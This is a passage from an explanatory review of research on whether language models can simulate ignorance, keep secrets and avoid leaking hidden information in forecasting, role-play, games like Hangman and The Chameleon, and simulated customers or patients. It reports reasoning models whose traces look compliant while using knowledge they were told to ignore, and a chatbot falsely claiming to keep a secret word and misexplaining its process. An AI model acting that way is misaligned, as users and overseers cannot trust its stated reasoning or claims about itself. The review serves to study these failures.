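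A designer can keep a secret from a character who should not know it by splitting the work between calls to the model. *Intra* uses one prompt to decide whether a player's action succeeds and others to write what the characters say, each with its own filtered log. The designer can include the secret in a call that decides what happens, and give the call that writes a character's lines only the events that character witnessed. The split does not help with a narrator, who has to describe the secret's consequences to the player, or a negotiator, who has to know their own limit to bargain. The input for those roles has to include the secret, so the designer must rely on instructions to keep the model from revealing it.

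## Telling a model to ignore information compared with withholding it

Researchers measure how well simulated ignorance works by comparing a model told to ignore some information with one that never had it. If the instruction worked perfectly, both would do equally well on tasks where the information helps.

### Forecasts of events the model has read about

Testing how well language models predict events can take years, because the events have to happen first. A quicker test is to ask about past events and tell the model to use only what people knew at an earlier date. But the model's training text, which runs up to a date called its knowledge cutoff, may already include what happened.

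Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this shortcut on nine models with about 470 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. For about 200 questions, the outcome came before the models' earliest knowledge cutoff, so every model had probably read it. For the rest, the outcome came after the latest cutoff, so the models did not know it. The prompt told each model to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, earlier than any of the outcomes, so the models had to simulate ignorance on the older questions. Li and colleagues averaged each model's three forecasts per question and computed the Brier score, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

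The study checks for leakage indirectly, by looking for scores that are too good to be explained by the permitted information, because the direct test would require a version of 2023 with different outcomes.

Without the instruction, the models averaged about 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. The instruction closed 48% of that gap. The remaining gap was 0.064 for the six ordinary models and 0.086 for the three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. Across all nine models it was about 0.07, as large as the gap between a calibrated forecaster who is always 60% confident, who scores 0.24, and one who is always 78% confident, who scores 0.17.

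The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on questions about politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models absorb heavily reported events more deeply, which would make elections and wars harder to ignore than a company's quarterly figures.

The models' written reasoning gave little sign of this. An automated audit found no reference to later events in 98.8% of the reasoning models' traces and 98.2% of the others'. Asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap only when the prompt set no cutoff. With a cutoff, the gap widened slightly, from 0.064 to 0.067 for the ordinary models and from 0.086 to 0.097 for the reasoning models. Li and colleagues think that training rewards reasoning models both for traces that appear to follow instructions and for right answers, so the models learn to produce reasoning that leads to an outcome already in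 their training data. This is a conjecture because the study did not vary the training.

In one of the paper's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. In its trace, it took 10–20% as a rough anchor from past wars, but it answered 4%, which was closer to the truth. A careful forecaster could have made the same adjustment honestly, so only the average over many questions can show whether the model used information it was told to ignore. The matching example of real ignorance is also doubtful, because it concerns a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by 1 January 2025, and Gemini's knowledge cutoff was that same month, so it could have read about the ceasefire.

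### Were the later questions harder?

Li and colleagues tested whether the gap arose simply because the newer questions were harder. They compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fall after GPT-5.1's knowledge cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136. Because both models answered the same questions, question difficulty cannot explain the difference between their scores.

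But the two models come from different companies and were trained on different data. They scored similarly, 0.21 and 0.23, on questions whose answers neither had seen, so a general difference in skill is unlikely. DeepSeek-V3.2 could still be better on the subjects that came up that quarter, and Li and colleagues don't give the number of questions or a margin of error for this comparison. DeepSeek-V3.2 may also have read useful background news from that autumn without having read the outcomes. Using that news would still violate the instruction to ignore everything since January 2023, but it would be a different failure from recalling the answer.

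Two other checks avoid comparing different models. Each model's quarterly scores worsened sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 in September 2024 and about 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in January 2025. Human forecasters on Metaculus, judged on their predictions from the first two weeks of each question, scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. Li and colleagues compare this difference of 0.011 with a model gap of 0.13, which appears to be the gap without the instruction. The 0.07 gap that remains with the instruction is a fairer comparison, and it is still more than six times the human difference.

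The study may understate the problem, because a model that ignored the instruction could still use what it knew of 2023 and 2024 as background for the newer questions. This would improve its score on those questions and make the measured gap smaller.

### What a pretended cutoff suppresses

The instruction works only partly, so Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, wrote three sets of questions to find out which knowledge it suppresses. The first set asks for facts that have changed, such as who the US president is, when the model is told to pretend that its knowledge ends in 2022. The second asks what words meant at an earlier date, such as "TikTok" in 2010, when it meant the sound of a clock. The third asks about the consequences of events after the pretended cutoff. A model with a cutoff in 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020,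 because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

The success rate, averaged over three models and two wordings of the instruction, was 82.5% for facts, 70.0% for word meanings and 19.2% for consequences. The models could usually avoid stating a fact when asked for it directly, but it still affected their answers to other questions. A game opponent with this weakness might correctly say that it doesn't know where the player is hiding, then avoid the corridor the player is watching.

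Reasoning models did much better on consequences. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% of them and OpenAI's o3 on about 51%, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17% for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues found larger gaps in reasoning models, but the two tests reward different things. Gao and colleagues offered two answers, one for the real cutoff and one for the pretended cutoff, and counted a success when the instruction made the model switch. A model can choose 2020 because it recognises 2021 as the answer to avoid, and so pass by using the information it was told to ignore. A forecasting question offers no such answer to avoid, so the model has to produce the probability that an uninformed forecaster would give. Knowing the outcome can pull that number towards the truth even if the model never mentions it. This difference could explain the apparent conflict, though neither study tests that explanation.

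Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to strengthen the instruction by adding a short recall step before the answer. In one version, the model states its pretended cutoff in a sentence. In another, it recalls relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their dates. The table gives the share of consequence questions each model answered correctly for the pretended date.

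| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction alone | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| With stated cutoff | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| With stated cutoff, then dated facts | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Stating the cutoff accounts for most of the improvement. Even with both steps, the models failed on 30% to 41% of the questions. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step halved its success rate. Asai and colleagues suspect that open-ended reasoning brings up related events from after the cutoff, which then influence the answer.

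These percentages depend heavily on the test. With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14% of consequence questions in Gao and colleagues' results and 57% in Asai and colleagues'. The later study kept only questions that all of its models answered correctly without a cutoff, which probably explains part of the difference. An improvement within one study is therefore more informative than a comparison of success rates between the two.

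Asai and colleagues also built a test from 900 historical events. They asked the model whether each event had occurred, with pretended cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. Llama's success rate rose from 72.0% with the instruction alone to 89.5% with both recall steps. However, the right answer is no under every cutoff, so a prompt that made the model deny every event would score 100%. A better test would include events from before the cutoff and check that the model still acknowledges them.

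### One model for every part, or one for each

Simulated conversations raise the same problem in another form, because one model can write both sides of a conversation while knowing what each side is hiding. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, compared three arrangements:

- In Script mode, one model sees both characters' goals and secrets and writes the whole conversation.
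- In Agents mode, a separate model plays each character and sees only that character's information.
- In Mindreaders mode, separate models play the characters, but each also sees the other's goals and secrets.

The scenarios included a buyer and a seller with private target prices, and two strangers at a party who each have a list of friends and must find out whether they know someone in common. Zhou and colleagues ran 450 simulations for each model (GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B) in each setting and had GPT-4 score how well the characters achieved their goals.

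The single writer and the mindreaders, which both had access to shared information, scored higher overall than separate agents. In the search for a mutual friend, mindreaders did about as well as the single writer, so access to information accounts for their advantage over separate agents. In bargaining, mindreaders did significantly worse than the single writer, which controls both parties and can have them agree. A mindreader knows the other side's price but controls only one party. The single writer's bargaining ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for separate agents, who tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely.

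Hidden information also visibly shaped the scripted conversations. The mutual friend's name first came up, on average, 13% of the way through a scripted conversation and 39% of the way through one between separate agents. In the scripts, one stranger would "guess" the right name almost at once. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations and then had it play separate characters, its sale rate rose from 30% to 93%, but its success in finding mutual friends barely improved. The model had learned to be agreeable and to name a friend early, but naming a friend early doesn't help an agent that hasn't seen the other list.

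When separate agents fail at a shared task, the cause may be conflicting goals or the difficulty of the task rather than missing information. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes a design that guards against these other causes by giving the agents a common goal and using tasks that a single agent can solve when it has all the facts. The facts that every agent sees favour a wrong option, and the agents can find the right one only by pooling what each alone knows.

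GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are now several generations old. In *Resonant Minds*, Shangguan, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison of Script and Agents modes with GPT-4o, which is newer but still a 2024 model. An automated judge scored the scripts higher than the separate agents for achieving goals (8.87 compared with 6.54 out of 10) but worse for revealing secrets (−2.33 compared with −1.77, on a scale from −10 to 0). In one script, a character mentions only "a personal situation", and the other replies that family comes first, although nobody has mentioned family.

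The 22 human raters saw much smaller differences. On five-point scales, they gave the scripts 3.82 for goals and 3.49 for keeping secrets, and the separate agents 3.76 and 3.41. The evidence that the gap persists in GPT-4o therefore comes mostly from an automated judge. Shangguan and colleagues also tested their own system, in which each agent infers the other's state of mind and chooses among several possible replies. The judge gave this system 7.92 for goals even though neither agent saw the other's private information, so better inference may partly make up for the information a realistic agent lacks.

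### Characters who should not know

Models playing characters routinely have to act as if they don't know something. A detective early in a novel should not know the ending, and a guard outside a locked room should not know what people said inside. TimeChara (Ahn and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this. *Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a test of characters at a particular point in a story, with separate components for time and place to guide their replies.

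*CHARM* (2026), a test with characters from many cultures, measures separately whether a model recognises the limits of a character's knowledge and whether it stays within them. It asks a historical figure whether they have heard of some modern concept, and separately asks a factual question about the concept without pointing out that it is modern. A model playing a medieval monk passes the first test but fails the second if it says the monk has never heard of electricity but explains how a battery works.

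Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, measured the same mismatch in game scenes. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A character who doesn't speak Spanish overhears them, and a companion asks what they said. The model playing the character receives the Spanish sentence and a record of which languages the character knows. Each scene has a twin that differs only in the object and place the mechanics name. Zhang counts how often replies name the fact from their own scene and subtracts how often they name the twin's fact, so that lucky guesses cancel out. This measure is close to the leakage test and stricter than the comparison between domains in τ²-bench.

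Across 11 open-weight models, the leak was 67 percentage points for speech the character could not understand and 72 for speech it could not hear. In one reply, the character complained of not understanding a word and then mentioned the parking lot from the speech. The models had mostly read the scene correctly. When Zhang asked them out of character whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly for at least 87% of scenes, and the leak was just as large, at 68 points, in the scenes they got right.

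The hidden facts also affected what characters did. When four of the models had to choose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact from one place to the other made them choose the matching place 49 to 63 percentage points more often.

Most of the strongest commercial models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 leaked at most 1 point, Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9. They still reported almost everything their characters were allowed to know, so they were not just refusing to answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked 26 points when the scene listed only the character's languages, but 3 with more reasoning effort. Size alone doesn't solve the problem, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, leaked more than 70 points.

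Models that leaked little or no unheard speech in one prompt format sometimes leaked much more in another. Gemma-4-31B's leak rose from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene's data, and Qwen3.8-27B's rose from 9 to 68 when only the character description changed. When Zhang changed the layout, character description, system prompt and question together, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four commercial models stayed at or below 1. A developer who tests a character in one prompt format and ships it in another may get a different result, even though the instruction still means the same thing.

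More reasoning helped Sonnet 5.5 here, while Li and colleagues' reasoning models leaked more. This may be because Zhang's scenes label the forbidden information, so a model that reasons longer can find the label and avoid the content, but facts learned in training have no label showing when the model learned them.

### Filtering the text and asking for a perspective

Suppose a story says that Anna put her keys in a drawer and left, and that Ben then moved them to a bag. A model that receives the whole story and is asked where Anna will look has to infer that she missed the move, then keep the bag out of its answer. If software deletes Ben's action before the model receives the story, the text mentions only the drawer, and a model that answers from the text will be right without having to infer what Anna knows.

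SimToM, a method by Wilf and colleagues, uses a language model to do the filtering. According to Zhang, it rewrites the text from a character's point of view before the question is answered. The answering step uses only the rewritten text, so its reliability depends on the rewrite. If the rewrite keeps Ben's action, that information can leak into the answer, and if it cuts too much, it may leave out where Anna put the keys.

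Other methods write out what each character can see but leave the original story in place. In *Social World Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model convert stories into a record of what each character observes and does at every step, then supplied both the record and the full text. On FANToM, a test with conversations that people join and leave, OpenAI's o1 answered every question correctly for 41.5% of conversations without the record and 62.3% with it. The record helped in 30 of 35 combinations of seven models and five tests. They object that methods like SimToM focus on one person and may lose the wider social context, which matters for a question about what Anna thinks Ben knows. But even with the record, o1 got at least one question wrong for more than a third of the conversations, and its input still contained everything a character should not know.

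Zhang tried both approaches on the same scenes. A prompt based on SimToM's idea had the model first list what the character perceives. This cut the leak by about 65% and lowered the use of permitted information by only 2 points. The other approach gave the model only what the character could observe, based on the game's own record of who can see, hear and understand what. This stopped the leak, and the character could still say what it had noticed, such as two mechanics talking in a foreign language. Games usually keep such records already, so developers can often build this filter without asking a model to judge anyone's perspective.

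For a novel, someone has to record which characters know what. Tang and colleagues built a memory system for characters from eight novels and attached to each fact a list of the characters who could know it. In one example, Inspector Lestrade should not confirm a deduction that Sherlock Holmes made at Baker Street, because Lestrade was not there. They wrote 4,386 multiple-choice questions, some about facts the character could know and some about facts the character could not know, where the right answer was to decline. The table compares the full system with versions that each lack one part.

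| Version | Correct on facts the character could know | Declined on facts it could not know |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 68.1% | 81.2% |
| No limit on which facts it retrieves | 55.0% | 49.8% |
| Limit with randomised labels | 30.5% | 77.2% |
| No store of facts | 10.8% | 93.1% |

With the same facts in store, removing the limit on what the character could retrieve cut correct refusals from 81.2% to 49.8%. However, a character given the wrong facts by random labels declined almost as often as one with the right facts, so much of the refusal comes from finding no useful fact to answer with. Accurate labels mainly help the character answer what it should know, which it did more than twice as often as with random labels. The test also favors the full system over rival systems, because the same labels limit what it retrieves and determine which questions it should decline.

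Tang and colleagues' characters answered 19% of the questions they should have declined. Some of those answers may have come from the model's memory of the novels, which a filter on the input can't remove. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) gives examples in which narrators of well-known films revealed things too early. One narrator was given a list of facts stating that Woody did not yet know Buzz Lightyear. It wrote that no sight or sound revealed Buzz's presence, which told the player Buzz's name. Leaving Buzz off the list would remove that prompt, but a model that recognises *Toy Story* may mention him anyway. For a second set of scenes, Zhang invented the characters and their communities so that no model could have read about them. A game designer with an original story has the same advantage until players publish walkthroughs and later models train on them.

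## Whether agents can keep a secret and stay consistent with it

Some agents are supposed to know things that the other participants don't. A Hangman host knows the word, a game master knows where the trap is, and a simulated patient in a training exercise may know its own diagnosis. These agents must keep the secret for as long as the rules require, and everything they say must be consistent with it.

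Sometimes the software supplies the secret and includes it in the model's input on every turn. Other times the agent has to invent the secret, as a chatbot does when asked to host Hangman. The harness may then discard the only text that contained the secret word as soon as the agent replies.

### A host with nowhere to keep a word

Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can’t Play Hangman*, prove that an agent that sees only the public conversation cannot guarantee both secrecy and consistency. In their model of such games, the host privately chooses a secret s from a set D before the first question. A fixed rule R then gives the correct reply to each question, based on the secret and the conversation so far. In Hangman, D is a dictionary, and R determines whether a guessed letter is in the word and where. The agent's replies follow

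y ~ π(· | H, x)

where H is the conversation so far, x is the player's latest message, y is the reply, and π gives the probability of each possible reply. The agent may answer at random, but its probabilities can't depend on anything except H and x. The proof has five steps:

1. If the secret is still safe, at least two secrets, s and s′, fit the conversation H.
2. The player can ask a question x that has different correct answers for s and s′.
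3. Consistency requires the agent to give one answer with certainty if the secret is s, and the other with certainty if it is s′.
4. H and x are the same in both cases, so the agent's probabilities are also the same.
5. No single set of probabilities can make two different answers certain.

An agent whose output doesn't depend on hidden state passes the leakage test but fails as a Hangman host, because a host's output has to depend on that state.

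Suppose that only "cat" and "car" are left, the board shows "ca_", and the player guesses T. A host with no stored word can choose at random whether to fill in the T or say that there isn't one. Either answer leaves exactly one word, so the host can play the rest of the game correctly and the player sees no mistake.

A host can run a word-guessing game with a whole dictionary without keeping a secret word. Before each reply, it picks a random word that fits everything said so far, answers as if that word were the secret, and then forgets it. Its answers never conflict, because at least one word always fits them all. If the host is equally likely to pick any remaining word, each answer is as likely as it would be from a host that had fixed a random word at the start. For example, if 12 of 30 remaining words have an E in third place only, both hosts give that answer 40% of the time. Nobody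 could tell the two hosts apart from their transcripts, no matter how many separate games the hosts played.

Whether this is a counterexample depends on what "consistent" means. Baldelli and colleagues define an agent as consistent if all its replies follow the rule for some fixed secret. Read literally, that includes the host that tosses a coin, since at the end of each game either "cat" or "car" fits every reply. The proof needs a stronger definition, in which the word is settled before the first question and every reply must follow the rule for that word. Step 3 relies on this definition because it treats the secret as either s or s′ when the conversation still fits both. The theorem is therefore correct about keeping to an earlier private choice, but it doesn't show that a host without memory must contradict itself.

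The secret must also be able to vary. A host that uses "planet" in every game can stay consistent without memory, and a new player would have no way to know the word. The proof excludes this host by requiring the agent to work for every word in D.

Copying the conversation can show whether the host has stored a word or makes a new choice each time it is asked. A tester stops the game at "ca_", makes two copies, and asks in one whether the word is "cat" and in the other whether it is "car". A host with a stored word says yes in exactly one copy. A host that tosses a fair coin for each answer does so only half the time. It says yes in both copies a quarter of the time and no in both a quarter of the time. Players could notice the same problem in a game with save files if they reload after a wrong guess and find that the word has changed.

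A real model may contradict itself even within one conversation. A host without a stored word has to check each new answer against all its earlier ones, instead of just looking at the word. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a guessing game in which the model claims to have picked an object and answers questions comparing it with other things. In one example, the model says the object is heavier than an elephant and later says it is lighter than a cat.

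### "I have thought of a word"

In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues asked three chatbots, running GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to host Hangman in their ordinary chat interfaces. Each claimed to have a word, drew the blanks, and answered when asked whether the word contained an A. Gemini's interface displays a summary of the model's reasoning, which showed that the model chose "GALAXY" on the first turn but used "JUNGLE" on the second, when it told the player that there was no A. The player could not have noticed the switch from the blanks, because both words have six letters.

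Gemini's claim to have a word in mind was therefore true when it made the claim but false one turn later. GPT-5.1 produced no visible reasoning, so it may never have had a word. Flawless play would not have been evidence that either model had kept a word in mind, because a host that chooses a new word every turn can play just as well.

The researchers then paused the game, asked each model whether the word was written anywhere it could see, and told it to admit it if the word was not. All three models answered that it was not. This is weak evidence that they understood their own situation, because the wording of the question strongly suggested that answer. Gemini's explanation was also partly wrong. It wrote that it had been comparing guesses with every word that fitted the board, but in the summary it used one word, "JUNGLE".

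Gemini offered to "lock in" a new word mentally, just after explaining that it could not store one. It also offered to print a hash, a code computed from the word, so the player could check at the end whether the word had changed. A hash would expose a change but not prevent one, because the model can't recover the word from it. A host without memory could more honestly say at the start that it can't store a word but will try to keep its answers consistent with at least one word.

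### Forked games with and without private notes

Baldelli and colleagues tested four open-weight models by asking different questions in copies of the same conversation. A simple program played four turns of each game, and the testers then copied the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of five others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate. One of the five candidates was the revealed secret, and the other four also fitted the conversation. The model passed if it said yes only to the revealed secret and had not named it earlier in the conversation.

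They used Hangman and a diagnosis game in which the model privately chose an illness and answered yes-or-no questions about symptoms. They compared the plain conversation with three ways of giving the model a private memory. One kept all its earlier reasoning. The other two added a page of notes, hidden from the player, to every prompt. In one of these, the model decided when to update the notes. In the other, the harness made a separate call to update them after every reply, while that turn's reasoning was still available. The table shows the share of 50 runs that passed, using the versions in which the model rewrites the notes in full.

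| Game and model | Conversation only | All reasoning kept | Notes updated when the model chooses | Notes updated every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 50% | 76% |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 72% | 98% |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 92% |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 78% | 100% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 66% | 46% | 70% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | 26% | 54% | 50% | 96% |
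| Diagnosis, Qwen3 32B | 12% | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B | 14% | 82% | 26% | 56% |

A host that picked a new candidate for every answer would pass about 8% of the time if only the five candidates were left. The Hangman scores without private memory range from 2% to 12%, similar to those of a host that had not chosen a secret word.

Private memory made a very large difference in Hangman. Notes updated every turn did better than keeping all the reasoning in five of the eight comparisons, even though Baldelli and colleagues treat keeping all the reasoning as the upper limit. The notes were usually under 100 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), about a tenth of the length of the full reasoning, and a model may find a secret more easily in a short note than in pages of old reasoning.

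Four existing memory products barely helped in Hangman, where agents using them scored between 0% and 14%. The products store what the participants say, such as the letters guessed, so they had no record of the word, which the host never said. However, one of them, Mem0, reached 50% in the diagnosis game with GPT-OSS 120B. Mem0 had no secret to retrieve there either, so the model was probably working out the same likely illness from the symptoms each time. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that an agent kept its original choice.

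The models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 20B usually denied every candidate, including the secret it had revealed in another copy. GPT-OSS 120B did the same in the diagnosis game but often confirmed several words in Hangman. If a model has stored no word, "no" is a true answer to every "Is the secret word X?" question. The testers allowed only yes or no, so a model could not give the better answer that it had no word.

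Qwen3 32B often named the illness it was supposed to keep secret in the diagnosis game, which explains why private memory hardly helped it. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that its training in helpfulness and openness overrode the game's rules, but they didn't vary the training to test this. Their opening message also called the model both "the attending physician" and "the host/patient", which may have made its role unclear. They counted a leak only when the secret's name appeared in the conversation, so they would have missed hints.

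Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that private notes make it harder for a player to see what the agent is doing. But if the developer saves the notes, a tester can check whether the agent's claim "I have thought of a word" was true and whether the word later changed.

### Which interfaces keep earlier reasoning

A model can keep a secret it invented only if its input on the next turn includes that secret. Since the Hangman demonstration, some interfaces have begun to keep a model's reasoning between turns. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's developer interface now keeps reasoning from all earlier turns for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, and several other recent models, as long as the developer sends it back. For older models, including the Sonnet 4.5 used in the demonstration, it keeps only the reasoning from the current turn.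 A consumer chat app may handle its history differently.

Saved reasoning may not contain a secret word, because recent Claude models set their own amount of reasoning and may skip it for a simple request, such as an invitation to play Hangman. The word can also be lost if the software changes models during a game. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning written by Claude Fable 5.1, so after a switch from Fable to Opus, the new host would have only the public conversation.

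OpenAI's guidance is less clear. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives an example in which the interface discards reasoning between the steps of a conversation. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that reasoning persists if the developer links each response to the last, but it also acknowledges a diagram in which earlier reasoning is discarded. This is probably because storing the reasoning and giving it to the model are separate steps. In *Responses API Context Management*, on OpenAI's forum, a developer quotes OpenAI's guide as stating that the model isn't given reasoning from older turns even if developers send it. But OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 test in July 2026 used a setting that kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning from one move to the next.

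OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop earlier reasoning once the model has given a final answer, so the Hangman experiment's condition without private memory matches the recommended use of the GPT-OSS models. In *Does deleting the "Thinking" block in Google AI Studio affect the next response?* on Google's forum, a developer quotes documentation saying that Gemini has no access to thoughts from earlier turns.

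Interfaces that do keep reasoning can restrict how testers examine it. Anthropic's *preserved thinking* explains that for some recent models, the interface checks whether anything before a piece of reasoning has changed. A tester can still copy a game and add a different question to each copy, as in the Hangman experiment. But if the tester edits an earlier message, for example to move an opponent from room A to room C, the interface rejects the request or removes the reasoning that followed. To run the leakage test, the tester must then replay the game from the edited message onward.

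### Clues that give away a supplied secret

When the software supplies the secret, the agent doesn't have to remember it and only has to avoid disclosing it. It can fail by volunteering the secret, by giving enough clues for others to infer it, or by revealing it when asked. For example, a simulated patient with appendicitis might open with "I have appendicitis", list every textbook symptom in its first message, or answer "yes" when the trainee asks whether it has appendicitis.

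Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, used the board game The Chameleon to measure how much others can infer about a secret from what LLM agents say. All four players see a list of 16 words. Three know which word is secret, and the fourth, the chameleon, doesn't. Each player in turn gives a one-word clue, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if the vote is wrong, and can still win after a correct vote by guessing the secret word.

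The informed players need clues that are clear enough to show one another that they know the secret, but vague enough not to reveal it to the chameleon. If the secret were "elephant" in a list of animals, the clue "trunk" would show that a player knew it but would also give it away. The table gives results from 100 games per model, with the same model playing every role.

| Model | Chameleon identified | Identified chameleon guessed the secret | Informed players won |
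|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 91% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% |

The informed players would have done better by ignoring the secret. If they gave meaningless clues and all voted for whoever spoke first, they would catch the chameleon in one game out of four. The chameleon would then have a 1 in 16 chance of guessing the word, so the informed players would win 23% of games.

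The low win rates reflect skilful guessing as well as poor concealment, since the same model played both sides. Against a GPT-5 chameleon, none of the other five models won more than 6% of games. But the clues did give the secret away, since GPT-4.1 as the chameleon could guess it about 85% of the time from the first informed player's clue alone and about 95% from all three. Later clues revealed less. Karabag and colleagues suggest that later players noticed the mistake and adjusted, but those players may also simply have avoided repeating the most obvious association.

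Telling the informed players to be cryptic helped only a little. The identified chameleon's success at guessing the secret fell from 86% to 68% for Llama and from 71% to 68% for Qwen3. Karabag and colleagues then tried steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. They found the pattern by comparing the model's activity when told to reveal more with its activity when told to reveal less. Steering cut the chameleon's success to 48% for Llama and 56% for Qwen3.

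For Llama, correct guesses fell from 38 in 44 games to 10 in 21, a drop unlikely to be chance. The informed players' wins rose only from 6 to 11 in 100 games, partly because steered players also identified the chameleon less often, and that rise could easily be chance. The result still suggests that the model could give vaguer clues than it did when instructed. Without any instruction, its internal activity matched a moderate level of disclosure, and Karabag and colleagues infer that it underestimated how much others could work out from its clues.

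### Customers and patients who say too much

User simulators mostly fail by volunteering information before the agent asks for it. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) had seven models play the customer in 375 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench family, while GPT-5.5 always played the support agent. The customer's instructions were to disclose information gradually and wait for the agent to ask. In one telecom conversation, the customer opened by giving his name and phone number before the agent asked for either.

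Premature disclosure was the most common failure, with 480 cases across about 2,600 conversations. The customer departed from its goal in 134 cases. Jain and Sandhu also measured how often each customer followed all its instructions, including those unrelated to disclosure. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 86% of conversations on average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 78% and GPT-5.4-mini in 60%.

These results complicate the case for giving simulated customers tools. That case rested on Barres and colleagues' review, in which telecom customers made fewer errors than retail customers. Jain and Sandhu found the reverse for all seven models. On average, the customer followed every instruction in 55% of telecom conversations and 82% of retail conversations. The two studies used different models and standards, and Jain and Sandhu's stricter standard counts early disclosures even when they look harmless. Tools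 can keep the phone's condition out of the customer's input, but they can't stop the customer from volunteering information the input already contains.

A benchmark that checks only whether the agent solved the problem will miss most premature disclosure. Such disclosure changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 percentage points on average, while departing from the goal lowered it by about 52. In successful conversations, agents whose customers disclosed too much received the same score with less investigation, making about one fewer tool call and asking slightly fewer questions. Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the marking criteria and applied them, and only one person audited a sample of its work, so these results call for some caution.

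*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) supports Phan and colleagues' suggestion that simulators volunteer information because they are trained as helpful assistants. In one test, Qwen 3.5 9B was given a user's goals and told to reveal them gradually. Steering the model away from its assistant role raised its score for pacing information from 1.30 to 3.08, because it stopped putting the whole goal in its first message. As in the Chameleon experiment, changing the model's internal activity worked when an instruction alone was not enough.

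Oversharing is also among the most common problems with simulated patients, according to *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026). One remedy is to keep facts out of the prompt until the patient should disclose them. *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) describes Sam, a simulated teacher with chronic work stress. At first, the prompt contains only neutral topics. When a trainee asks how long she has been in her job, Sam replies, "A couple of years. It's a job." After the trainee asks enough open questions and reflects her answers back well, the software adds to the prompt an incident at work and tension with her girlfriend.

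The model can't leak those facts before they enter its input, but it also can't stay consistent with them. If a trainee asks about Sam's home life too early, the model might invent a happy relationship that the next set of facts contradicts. The Hangman host has the same problem, except that here the secret is already stored in the software, outside the model's input. The instruction to stay vague reduces the risk because the patient makes fewer claims that later facts could contradict.

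Designers of tests face a similar choice. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), which tests personal assistants, gives the simulated user a fixed list of requests but leaves the user's preferences out of its input. The simulated user in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) has the hidden details, but it reveals one only when a language model judges that the question matches it. It deflects other questions without hinting at what remains hidden. This simulated user is meant to reveal details when asked good questions, but answering a vague question or adding details nobody asked for would be an error.

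A check that only looks for a direct statement of the secret will miss text that lets a reader infer it. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) reproduces a filter prompt that rejects a medical case summary if it states the diagnosis directly. A summary that mentions a child's daily insulin injections could pass, even though a reader could easily guess diabetes from it. The Chameleon experiment suggests that a better check is to give the text to readers who don't know the secret and see how often they guess it.

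### Declining to answer and lying

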